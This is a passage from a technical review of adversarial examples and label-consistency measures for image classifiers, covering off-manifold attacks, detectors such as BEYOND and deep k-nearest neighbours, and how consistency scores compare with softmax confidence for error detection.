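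Since the program defines the manifold, the experiment shows that a classifier can be right almost everywhere on a manifold even though most images on it have an error close by, just off the manifold. Most points just off the manifold may still be classified correctly, because the attack searches for the worst ones. The experiment also can't show that classifiers of photographs behave the same way. SineNet images contain no noise, so any stray change to a pixel takes them off the manifold. Random noise of length 0.15 would change each of the 3,600 pixels by about 0.0025, less than one brightness level out of 256, and a photograph with that much extra noise would still be an ordinary photograph.

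Kindermans and Staats consider it extremely hard to decide whether an altered photograph is on the data manifold, partly because lenses and image compression also distort photographs. They expect that classifiers trained on a dataset like ImageNet, but larger and with cleaner labels, would still have adversarial inputs.

### A conflicting result

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) report in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. One of their attacks changes the latent code of a generative model, much as Stutz and colleagues did. The table compares this attack with an ordinary pixel attack. Adversarial training here means training on images altered by the pixel attack.

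| Dataset and training | Accuracy without attack | Under pixel attack | Under latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet, standard | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

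The latent attack is much stronger than the pixel attack only against classifiers with adversarial training, which evidently gives little protection against the latent attack. Both attacks nearly always succeed against standard classifiers, with the pixel attack doing slightly better on MNIST and ImageNet.

Xiao and colleagues derive that when data vary only in some directions, ordinary attacks concentrate on the directions without variation, which are off the manifold. They therefore agree with Stutz and colleagues about ordinary attacks, but the two groups disagree about how easy it is to find errors on the manifold. At least three differences in method could explain this disagreement.

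The first problem is that the decoder only approximates the manifold. A latent attack finds images that the decoder can generate, including some that no camera would produce. If the classifier fails on a malformed frog, that image is off the true manifold even though the search stayed on the decoder's approximation of it. Stutz and colleagues had this problem with celebrity faces, where most of their on-manifold adversarial images were not very realistic. The photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are also much harder to model than letters.

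Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack without a generative model, which could change an image only along the directions in which training images of its class vary most. On CIFAR-10, an attack along the top 500 directions cut accuracy to 12%, compared with 22% for the bottom 500. But these directions span a flat space, which can contain much more than the curved manifold inside it. For example, points on a circle vary in two directions that span the whole plane, so the attack could move a point to the centre of the circle and still count as on-manifold.

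The attacks also differ in how much they can change an image. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, while the latent attack had no pixel limit, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that its images can be far from the originals. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) found in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that an attack restricted to an estimated manifold had to move images 3.6 to 6.2 times as far as an unrestricted attack. On-manifold attacks will therefore look weak under a tight pixel limit, even if they look strong without one.

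Larger changes are also more likely to alter the true label, so the classifier's new answer may be correct. Both groups use class-specific generative models to preserve the label. Kindermans and Staats instead recompute it, and they object that treating each class as a separate surface leaves out ambiguous images, such as a 7 that nobody can distinguish from a 1.

SineNet gives the most convincing evidence of these experiments about where errors lie, because it checks both the manifold and the label. But its classifier had far more training data than those of Xiao and colleagues, and on-manifold errors become more common as test error rises, so ordinary photograph classifiers may well have more of them than SineNet suggests. A low test error doesn't rule this out, since a small region of errors can be close to most images.

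### The dimpled-manifold account

Shamir and colleagues also propose an explanation for why the errors are so close to real images. Training tests a classifier only on images near the manifold, so it hardly constrains the decision boundary (the set of inputs where the predicted label changes) anywhere else. If the training images were red and blue dots on a flat sheet, they suggest, training would first bring the boundary close to the whole sheet, then bend it into shallow dimples that pass just below the red dots and just above the blue ones. Vertical walls through the sheet could also separate the dots, but with dimples, the shortest way from a dot across the boundary is straight up or down, off the sheet.

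They observed both phases in small networks trained on points along a line or on a flat sheet. For CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated, which is consistent with the account but doesn't confirm that dimples form.

The measurements on real images are weaker evidence for dimples. Shamir and colleagues used autoencoders to estimate the manifold, then divided the length of each adversarial change by the length of its on-manifold part. A random change would give a ratio of √(n/k), which is 7 for MNIST, 4.9 for CIFAR-10 and 6.5 for ImageNet. The measured ratios were 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5, so only on CIFAR-10 were the changes more perpendicular to the manifold than random ones. On-manifold attacks also had to move images farther, but dimples aren't needed to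 explain that. If the boundary near an image were flat and tilted at random, an on-manifold attack would need about √(n/k) times the distance, and the measured multiples were 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7.

The manifold estimates were also imprecise. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's reconstruction of a photograph was on average 7.88 away from the original, about 26 times the length of an average attack. So adversarial changes may be nearly perpendicular to the manifold mostly because the manifold has few dimensions, whether or not the boundary has dimples.

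### Tests with diffusion models

Diffusion models could approximate the manifold of photographs better than the decoders of 2018, but recent work has used the off-manifold claim more than it has tested it. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards images that a classifier mislabels. For 12 pairs of classes, these images formed clusters between the true class and the target class in plots of the classifier's internal features. Such plots show how the classifier responds to the images, not how probable the images are. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) assumes that ordinary attacks move mostly perpendicular to the manifold, and uses operations such as resizing to keep its own attack closer to it.

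*GeoDetect* (2026) does test the claim, but it uses the internal representations of models that process both images and text, not a diffusion model. The representations of attacked images extended further in directions that clean images rarely use. This result again describes the model's response, and an image can produce an unusual response without being unusual itself.

A test that uses a diffusion model would have its own limits. *When Scores Learn Geometry* (2025) trained a network of the kind used in diffusion models on points from an ellipse. At a low noise level, the standard sampling method produced samples distributed substantially differently from the data, although a modified method covered the ellipse evenly. A diffusion model may therefore locate a manifold well but misjudge how often inputs occur in each part of it, which a tester needs to know.

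### What "adversarial" implies about typicality

A tester can infer little about how typical an input is from the fact that it is adversarial, because typicality depends on the search that produced it. If the search made small changes to an image's pixels, the altered image is almost certainly off the data manifold, but the original may be entirely typical. The failure still matters if the classifier also fails under random noise of a similar size, because cameras produce noise. If the classifier fails only when the change is in the direction the attacker chose, ordinary use is unlikely to trigger the failure.

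If the search instead changed a latent code or an object's pose, the resulting input may well lie on the manifold. Its typicality then depends on how probable that code or pose is. These probabilities are set by design in FONTS and SineNet, but a tester has to estimate them for photographs of school buses.

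## How is the consistency of labels around an input measured?

Label consistency is the share of an input's neighbours that receive the same label as the input. A tester can use it to check whether a failure persists under small random changes. The score depends heavily on what counts as a neighbour, which can be a randomly altered copy of the input, the altered copy that does most to change the label, or a different image that the classifier represents similarly.

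### The procedure and its sampling error

To measure consistency under random changes, a tester chooses a type of change, such as Gaussian noise or a slight rotation, and a maximum or typical size for it, called the radius. The tester then makes n altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy and computes

label consistency = (number of copies that receive the input's label) / n

Consistency is measured against the classifier's own label for the unaltered input, whether or not that label is correct. If the classifier labels a bus as a boat, a consistency of 1 means that it labeled every altered copy as a boat too.

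With few copies, the score is imprecise. Suppose 9 of 10 copies keep the label. The textbook 95% interval, 0.9 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10), runs from 0.71 to 1.09, although no share can exceed 1. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true share that would put the observed share p̂ within 1.96 standard errors, which gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

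If 9 of 10 copies keep the label, the interval for the true share is about 0.60 to 0.98. If 900 of 1,000 do, it is about 0.88 to 0.92. Even 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true share of 0.72, so ten copies are too few to distinguish a very stable label from one that changes a quarter of the time.

The interval accounts for random sampling of the altered copies, but not for the choice of radius. A tester who knows how noisy a camera is can match the radius to that noise. Otherwise, the tester can set the radius from the data. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) uses a fraction of the median distance between an input and its nearest training example, so that the altered copies stay closer to the input than other data usually are.

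### Why random neighbours miss the worst case

Nearly all randomly perturbed copies of an input can keep its label even when a tiny change in the right direction would alter it. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values, the classifier's decision boundary near it is flat and 0.03 away, and a tester adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each value. Each draw moves the image by about 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.55, which is about 18 times the distance to the boundary. But only the component of that movement directly toward the boundary determines whether the label changes, and this component is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01. It must exceed three standard deviations to cross the boundary, which happens in about 0.13% of draws.

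The label consistency is therefore 99.87%, and a tester who draws 100 copies has only about a 13% chance of seeing any change. An attacker who knows the direction needs to move the image by only 0.03. Consistency also depends heavily on the radius. With noise of 0.03 per value, consistency for the same image falls to 84%, and with noise of 0.1 it falls to 62%.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove a general version of this result. If a flat boundary lies at distance ε from an image with d values, and the tester draws points uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the image, then

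chance of a label change ≤ ½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2)

For ε = 0.03, δ = 0.55 and d = 3,072, the limit is about 0.55%. For a fixed ratio of ε to δ, it shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

They also tested real networks, each trained to separate two classes from a standard dataset. For every image that a gradient-based attack could change, they drew 2,000 random changes from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack's length, and recorded whether any of them caused an error. The table gives median results on test images. Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing, and GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs.

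| Dataset | Images open to attack | Of these, changed by random draws at 2× the attack's length | At 5× | At 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |

For a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, whose images have far more pixel values, the attack worked on 94.2% of images. Random changes up to ten times as long as the attack's change affected only 2.5% of those images.

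These results support the main point, but they don't fit the flat-boundary formula closely. Under the formula, the chance that a random change ten times the attack's length alters a CIFAR-10 label is at most about one in ten million per draw. Even with 2,000 draws, random changes should have altered the labels of at most 0.02% of the images, but Sutton and colleagues observed 41%. Either real boundaries curve towards the image in some places, or the attack often missed the closest point on the boundary. A tester therefore can't reliably use the formula to convert a failure rate under random noise into a distance to the nearest error.

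Sutton and colleagues found that training on CIFAR-10 images with even large amounts of added noise hardly made models less vulnerable to attack and greatly reduced their accuracy. Kindermans and Staats had much better results with noise training on SineNet, but they had 66 million training images.

Testers search for the worst case by attacking the classifier. A successful attack shows that the nearest error is no farther away than the altered image. A failed attack proves little, since a better one might succeed. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that computing exactly how often a network withstands all permitted changes is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large network. The paper mostly studies classifiers that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the list of logits never moves farther than the input does. If distance is measured in L2, changing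 the input by t then shrinks the gap between two logits by at most √2 × t. So if the top logit leads the next by 2, no change shorter than 1.41 can alter the label, and this can be established without a search.

Carlini and colleagues used the size of the smallest change that alters a model's label for an image as one of their five scores of how well a training set represents that image. This score and the consistency of labels under random noise can rank images differently, so a tester needs to report which one they used.

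Random neighbours can still reveal some attacked images. If an attack stops as soon as the label changes, the image is just past the boundary, and on a flat boundary about half of its noisy copies get the original label back. If the attack continues until the image is 0.03 past the boundary, noise of 0.01 per value leaves 99.87% of the copies with the wrong label, so the attacked image looks as stable as the clean one.

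### Estimating rare label changes

If only 0.13% of random copies change label, estimating that rate to within a tenth of its value by counting takes about 280,000 copies. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) try to do it with about 1,000 by using the classifier's probabilities instead of just its labels.

For each altered copy, the method records the highest probability that the classifier gives to any label other than the original one. A copy counts as a failure only if this probability exceeds a threshold of 60%, because a safety-critical system is expected to warn its operator when its confidence is low. If the recorded probabilities follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation are enough to estimate how many exceed the threshold. In one example the mean was 0.499 and the standard deviation 0.059, so the threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives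 a robustness score of about 96%.

This score differs from label consistency. A copy receives another label whenever that label's probability is above 50%. That probability has a mean of 0.499, so this happens for about half of the copies, and the image with a robustness score of 96% has a label consistency of about 50% at best.

The assumption of normality usually failed on the raw numbers. When Levy and Katz tested a classifier on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, changing each pixel value by at most 0.04, the assumption held for fewer than 13% of the images. They therefore apply a Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each number x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, and choose λ to make the result as close to normal as possible. They then test for normality again and return no score if the numbers still fail. With the transformation, the method produced a score in 82% of runs in one experiment and 90%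 in another.

The normality test does not seem to guarantee that the scores are sound, although Levy and Katz regard it as a guarantee. In another of their examples, the threshold is 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal curve puts only about one copy in 10,000 above it. A sample of 1,000 would usually contain no copies that extreme, so the test can't check the part of the curve that determines the score. The estimate is reasonable if the tail is normal, but could otherwise be wrong by a large factor.

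The method's estimated rate of confident errors differed between classes, averaging 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks. However, a class average would be a poor guide to any single test input, because the standard deviation across cat images was 8.8 percentage points. Most cat images probably had rates close to zero, and a few had high ones.

### Neighbours in a learned representation

Neighbours can also be other data points. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds an input's neighbours in the training set by comparing a classifier's internal activations at every layer. This is closer to measuring how well the training set represents the input, because the neighbours are real examples with labels from the dataset.

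The method runs the input through the network and, at each layer, finds the k training examples with the most similar activations. For each possible label j, it counts the neighbours across all layers that have some other label. This count is the nonconformity of the input with label j. The method then compares the count with those for a calibration set of labelled examples that played no part in training:

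p(j) = share of calibration examples whose nonconformity is at least as high as the input's

The predicted label is the one with the highest p. That highest value is called the credibility of the prediction, and 1 minus the second-highest value is called its confidence.

Suppose a network has three layers and k is 75, the value that Papernot and McDaniel used, so an image of a digit has 225 neighbours. If 200 of them are 3s and 25 are 8s, the nonconformity is 25 for the label 3 and 200 for the label 8. If 60 of 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of 25 or more, and none reaches 200, the prediction is 3 with a confidence of 1 and a credibility of 0.08. No other label is a serious alternative to 3. The 89% of neighbours that are 3s would look like strong support on its own, but 92% of ordinary images have stronger support from the training data.

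The method barely changed accuracy on handwritten digits, house numbers or traffic signs. On rotated or otherwise transformed images, and on images from classes not in the training set, its average credibility was below 10%, while the networks' softmax confidence was between 20% and 50%. Papernot and McDaniel also report low credibility for attacked images.

The method performed worse in later tests on harder images. Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, adapted it into a detector and tested it on separating clean CIFAR-10 images from attacked ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 across seven attacks, and it was close to chance against the strongest. One possible reason is that a strong attack moves an image's activations among those of the wrong class, where the nearest training examples agree with the wrong label.

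Their own method, the latent neighbourhood graph, stores the final-layer activations of a set of clean images and of attacked versions of the same images, so an input's neighbours can include attacked images. For a new input, it collects the five nearest stored images and the five nearest to each of those, then keeps the ones closest to the input. It links the input to all of these neighbours, and links two neighbours to each other if the distance between them is below a cut-off. A second neural network, trained on such graphs, classifies the input as clean or attacked. This network uses the neighbours' positions and links but not their class labels, so the method no longer measures label consistency.

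The graph detector worked much better than deep k-nearest neighbours when it was trained on the same kind of attack it was tested on. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.91 for projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes many small steps, and 0.84 for AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. When Abusnaina and colleagues trained it on a different attack, these fell to 0.63 and 0.58. On ImageNet, the AUROC for PGD fell less, from 0.98 to 0.90. At least on CIFAR-10, the detector seems to have learned more about where particular attacks move images than about what makes an image unusual.

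### BEYOND

*Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents BEYOND, a detector that needs no attacked examples and makes an input's neighbours from the input itself. It creates 50 altered versions of an image with operations such as rotation and colour changes, and a second model labels them. This model learned its internal representation through self-supervision, which here means training without labels to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image. The detector counts how many of the 50 labels match the original classifier's label for the unaltered image.

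BEYOND also counts how many of the 50 versions have a representation in the second model close to that of the image itself. It flags the image if either count is too low, with thresholds chosen so that it flags 5% of clean images. He and colleagues expected the two checks to be hard to defeat together. An attacker needs a large change to mislead the second model on all 50 versions, but a large change also tends to separate their representations from that of the attacked image.

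At this threshold, BEYOND detected between 83% and 93% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, depending on the attack, when the attacker did not know about the detector. On ImageNet, the range was 61% to 90%. Against an attack designed to evade detectors, the system handled 88% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when each pixel value could change by at most 0.01. This fell to 13.8% when the limit was 8/255, or about 0.03, but combining BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier raised it to 94.5%. These are the designers' own results from 2022, and defences against attacks have often done worse when other people tested them later.

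He and colleagues call the agreement count "label consistency", but a low count can mean either that the image is close to a decision boundary or only that the two models label it differently. On ImageNet, the classifier was right on 80.86% of clean images and the second model on 68.30%, so one model was right and the other wrong on at least 12.6% of clean images. This may partly explain why detection was weaker on ImageNet. To measure how stable one classifier is around an input, a tester would need to label the neighbours with that same classifier.

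### When the true label changes

A classifier can label an input and its neighbours consistently but wrongly. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) therefore distinguishes robustness from astuteness. A classifier is robust at an input if it gives every neighbour within some radius the same label as the input. It is astute there if it gives them all the input's true label. If ten classes are equally common, a classifier that always answers "cat" is robust at every image but astute only at the 10% that show cats.

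Astuteness makes sense as a goal only if an input's neighbours have the same true label as the input. Yang and colleagues examine this with r-separation, the property that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2r apart. They measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class, with pixel values between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212, so r is 0.106, over three times the typical attack size of 0.031. On the house-number dataset SVHN, the smallest distance was 0.094, so r is 0.047, which is also above the typical attack size of 0.031, but only after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257.

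If classes are r-separated, meaning that inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can in principle be both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of size r. The proof uses a classifier that gives each input the label of the class with the closest possible member. Suppose an attacker changes an image of a cat by less than r. The altered image is less than r from the original and more than r from every image of another class, so the classifier still labels it "cat".

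This proves that such a classifier exists but doesn't show that anyone can train it, since it requires knowledge of every possible image of each class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* concludes that robust classifiers that also work on new images are hard to learn, and that the amount of training data is very important.

R-separation gives a tester reason to treat a label change within r as the classifier's error, because no known image of another class is nearby. In the earlier example with noise of 0.01 per pixel value, almost no draw changes any value by more than 0.05, well below the 0.106 for CIFAR-10. However, the smallest distance between classes can only shrink as images are added to a dataset. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't prove separation for the whole distribution, but they argue that close pairs are rare enough not to appear in the test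 sets.

Separation between real images also doesn't determine how people would label the images in between. On MNIST, r is about 0.37, which is enough to add a visible grey stroke to a black background. Such a stroke could turn a 3 into something many people would read as an 8, even if no 8 in the dataset is that close to the original.

Label consistency favors wrong answers when a change to the input alters its true label. For example, a 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a classifier that correctly changes its answer loses consistency, while one that still answers "6" keeps a perfect score. The tester can avoid this by using only changes that preserve the label, or by finding the true label of each altered copy and measuring accuracy instead. With photographs, a person usually has to determine the true label.

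### Consistency across equally accurate models

A label can also be stable within one trained model but differ in another that is just as accurate. Models that differ only in random training choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, often disagree about individual inputs. Banerjee and colleagues therefore measure consistency across an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions they average.

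Their score applies to tasks with two possible labels. If f_k(x) is the probability that model k gives to one of the labels, and v_1, …, v_S are random perturbations of the input, the score is

|average of f_k(x) over the models − ½| − average of |f_k(x) − f_k(v_j)| over models and perturbations

The first term is high if the averaged prediction is far from an even split. The second is a penalty for how much the perturbations change each model's output. If three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 and the first term is 0.3. If the perturbations change the outputs by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.25. If the probabilities are instead 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the outputs change by the same amount, the score is 0.05. In both cases, every perturbed copy could keep its label under every model, so the share of copies that keep their label would not distinguish the two.

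Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on language models, adding the perturbations to the models' internal representation of the text. For one task, predicting whether two sentences meant the same thing, they trained 100 versions of the language model BERT with different random choices. All had error rates within three percentage points of the best one. The researchers then sent low-scoring predictions for human review. With a single model, about 40% of the wrong predictions scored too high to be reviewed. This fell to about 25% with three models and about 15% with all 100, with most of the improvement achieved by ten models.

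The remaining 15% were errors that were scored as safe. Banerjee and colleagues point out that models can agree and all be wrong.

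## Does label consistency measure typicality or the model's confidence?

The input with the highest density can also have the lowest label consistency. Suppose inputs are single numbers from two equally common classes, distributed as N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), which are Gaussians with means −1 and 1 and variance 1. The best classifier has its decision boundary at 0, where the combined density also peaks, at 0.242. If a tester adds symmetric noise to the input 0, half of the noisy copies fall on each side of the boundary, so the input's label consistency is one half.

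The input 8 has a density of only about 5 × 10^−12 because it is seven standard deviations from the nearer mean. Yet its label consistency is nearly perfect, because noise with a standard deviation of 1 would have to move it by eight standard deviations to change its label. Density falls steadily with distance from 0 while label consistency rises, so the two scores rank all inputs in opposite orders.

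Confidence gives the same ranking as consistency here. The probability of the more likely class at x is 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|)), which is 0.5 at x = 0, 0.88 at x = 1 and above 0.999999 at x = 8.

In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál use the same two distributions, shifted by one, to criticise learning methods that look for decision boundaries in sparse regions. The best boundary here lies at the densest point, so such a method would avoid it.

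### What must hold of the data

Consistency tracks density only if decision boundaries pass through regions of low density. *Minimum Density Hyperplanes*, a 2015 paper on clustering, treats this as equivalent to the cluster assumption that each dense cluster of inputs belongs to a single class. Ben-David and colleagues describe a formal version by Rigollet, which considers only the inputs above a chosen density level. These inputs form one or more connected regions, and the best label must be the same throughout each region, apart from thin strips. With a level of 0.1, the example above has one region, from about −2.2 to 2.2. The best label changes in the middle of this region, so the assumption fails.

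If the means move to −4 and 4, the assumption holds at that level. The density at 0 is then only 0.00013, compared with 0.2 at each mean, and low consistency indicates a sparse region. But the input 8 still has nearly perfect consistency, although its density is 0.00007, about half that at 0. So consistency measures typicality only if inputs in sparse regions also lie near a boundary. This seems unlikely for photographs, since a bus painted in a strange pattern may be atypical without looking any more like a truck.

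Some evidence suggests that the first condition holds in trained networks. *Improving classifier decision boundaries using nearest neighbors*, a 2023 paper, compares distances between the activations of ImageNet images. Correctly classified images were closer to their neighbours than misclassified ones, which is consistent with dense classes with sparse borders. However, training pushes the classes apart in a network's activations, so this result doesn't show that the images themselves are arranged this way.

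### Inputs far from all training data

Many real networks behave like the classifier in the example when an input is far from the data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes each logit as a linear function within each region. If a tester multiplies an input by larger and larger numbers, the input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the multiplier, and the softmax confidence approaches 1.

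The proof assumes a mild condition that no two classes have logits with identical slopes in the region. Label consistency also approaches 1, because noise of a fixed size can change the logits by only a limited amount while the margin keeps growing. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit.

They also prove that radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training inputs, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. But that wouldn't fix label consistency, because a classifier with suitably low confidence on strange inputs can still label them consistently. Suppose the logits for the two classes are e^(−(x + 1)²) and e^(−(x − 1)²). At x = 8 both are almost zero, so the confidence is about 0.5. The second logit is still slightly larger there, as it is for every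 copy above 0, so the label consistency is nearly perfect.

### The Decision Consistency Framework

Kalita and Singh studied what consistency adds to confidence in ordinary image classifiers. Their Decision Consistency Framework makes six altered copies of each image:

- a rotation by 2°
- a 10% increase in brightness
- a 10% increase in contrast
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel value
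- a slight blur
- JPEG compression at quality 75

Label stability is the share of the six copies that keep the classifier's original label, so it is label consistency with a fixed set of neighbours. Confidence deviation is the average absolute change in the highest class probability. The combined score is

½ × label stability + ½ × (1 − confidence deviation)

Suppose a classifier labels an image "bus" with a confidence of 0.9. It then labels five of six copies "bus" with a confidence of 0.85 each, and the sixth "truck" with a confidence of 0.6. The label stability is 5/6, or 0.83, the confidence deviation is (5 × 0.05 + 0.3) / 6, or 0.09, and the combined score is 0.87.

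Confidence deviation misses a change of label if the confidence stays the same. If the model labels the original "bus" at 0.9 and the copy "truck" at 0.9, the deviation is zero. *TriScore* (2026), which detects inputs from outside the training distribution, makes a similar objection to scores that compare only how spread out the probabilities are, and instead compares the full list of class probabilities before and after a flip or a crop. Kalita and Singh also tried a full comparison, but it raised the average AUROC of their combined score for detecting errors only from 0.819 to 0.828.

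The size of a change in pixels was a poor guide to its effect. On CIFAR-10, compression moved images about half as far in L2 distance as the brightness change did, but it changed 21.7% of predicted labels, compared with 2.8% for brightness. To check whether the images still showed their original classes, a vision-language model judged 360 altered images and 60 unaltered ones. It gave all 420 their original class, but no people checked them.

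### When a change in the logits can change the label

An altered copy can receive a new label only if its logits move far enough to close the logit margin. Let γ be the margin of the original image and Δ the list of changes in its logits, known as the logit displacement. Kalita and Singh prove that a label change requires

γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the L2 length of the list. The proof has three steps:

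1. Before the change, the original class leads every other class by at least γ. If another class catches up, its logit must have risen relative to the original one by at least γ.
2. That relative rise is at most the sum of the absolute changes in the two logits, so this sum is also at least γ.
3. The squares of these two changes add up to at most ‖Δ‖². Two numbers whose squares add up to at most ‖Δ‖² have a sum of at most √2 × ‖Δ‖.

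For example, suppose the logits are 5 for "bus", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "boat", so the margin is 3. The shortest displacement that produces a tie lowers "bus" by 1.5 and raises "truck" by 1.5, and its length is 3/√2, or about 2.12. Unlike the earlier result for 1-Lipschitz classifiers, this one holds for any classifier because it uses the movement of the logits directly. A long displacement doesn't always change the label, though. If every logit rises by 10, the label stays the same. Kalita and Singh also use the inequality to certify that a label won't change.

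The inequality also explains why label consistency and confidence can differ between models. Dividing all of a model's logits by ten lowers its confidence, but every image and every altered copy keeps its label because the margin and the displacement shrink by the same factor. In one experiment that came close to this case, a final layer trained for only 50 steps had an average confidence of 0.255, compared with 0.963 for the fully trained version, but its label consistency was 0.909, compared with 0.943. Label consistency depends on the margin relative to the displacement, so it can match confidence only in how it ranks inputs within one model, and only if the displacements don't change that ranking.

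### The redundancy condition

Label stability and confidence deviation depend only on the original logits and the six displacements. The original logits are available without altered copies, so only the displacements can add information. Kalita and Singh state that the displacements add none when, among images with the same original logits, their distribution is the same whether the classifier is right or wrong. In that case, the probability that a prediction is correct depends only on the original logits, and no error detector that also uses consistency can have a higher AUROC than the best detector that uses those logits alone.

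A model might assign identical logits to 200 images, labeling 150 correctly and 50 incorrectly. If blur changes 10% of the labels in each group, it changes 15 right labels and 5 wrong ones. When an image's label changes, the original label still has a 75% chance of being right, the same as for all 200 images. If blur instead changes 10% of the right labels and 60% of the wrong ones, that chance falls to 15/45, or 33%, so consistency helps identify wrong labels.

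The condition compares consistency with the best use of the logits, which may not be softmax confidence. A consistency score could therefore beat softmax confidence even if the condition holds.

To test the condition, Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each of 84 runs into ten groups by margin. Within these groups, the size of the displacement separated correct from incorrect predictions with an average AUROC of only 0.515. The AUROC was above 0.5 in 37 of the 84 runs, about as many as expected by chance. The test is approximate because images with the same margin can still differ in their other logits, but the result is close to what the condition predicts.

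### Results on clean images

The largest comparison used four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Kalita and Singh froze the networks' weights and trained only a new final layer on each of four datasets, which gave 16 combinations. They measured how well each score ranked correct predictions above wrong ones. Softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.876. The combined score averaged 0.819, which is 0.057 lower (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and it was lower in all 16 combinations. Label stability alone scored only 0.700.

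The combined score also did worse than softmax confidence in other models, but by a smaller margin. For transformers, its AUROC was 0.855, compared with 0.891 for softmax confidence. For 14 networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.904 and 0.920.

Label stability failed to find errors that a classifier makes with high confidence, which is where a consistency measure would be most valuable. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, its AUROC was 0.508, practically chance, compared with 0.692 for the combined score and 0.773 for the logit margin. Label stability has only seven possible values, from 0/6 to 6/6, and most confident predictions probably get the highest one, so it can't separate most of them. Each run had only about 15 errors among roughly 600 confident predictions, so a result from any single run would be unreliable.

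Stronger changes didn't help either. On the CIFAR-10 networks, raising all six changes to the highest of five strength levels lowered the combined score's AUROC from 0.903 to 0.755.

In an earlier paper, *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) were more optimistic. They proposed that correct predictions should be more stable than wrong ones under changes such as a flip, a blur or a conversion to grey. On STL-10, a set of object photographs, they measured how much each change altered the class probabilities. Used alone to detect errors, this measure had an AUROC between 0.708 and 0.809, depending on the change, while softmax confidence had 0.807. A small network trained to predict errors from the logits did better, reaching 0.813 with the logits of the original image and 0.846 when it also received those of all five altered versions.

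The two papers may be compatible. The network that Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained could use everything in the logits of the altered images, including which class they supported, while label stability measures only whether the top label changed. Kalita and Singh found a similar benefit when they averaged the class probabilities over several versions of an image and used the highest average as the score. On the 14 CIFAR-10 networks, this score had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for softmax confidence. So altered copies can improve the estimate of which class is right, even if counting how often their labels differ adds little.

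Softmax confidence has also performed well compared with other kinds of scores. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* compares many failure detection methods and finds a simple softmax baseline the best overall. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt et al. tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, and no advanced method consistently beat the softmax baseline.

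### Noise corruptions

The redundancy condition should fail if something, as noise can, has distorted the original logits and an altered copy partly removes the distortion. Kalita and Singh tested the 14 CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of test images with 19 kinds of corruption. On the four kinds of noise, the combined score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit margin's. On blurred images it was about 0.04 lower.

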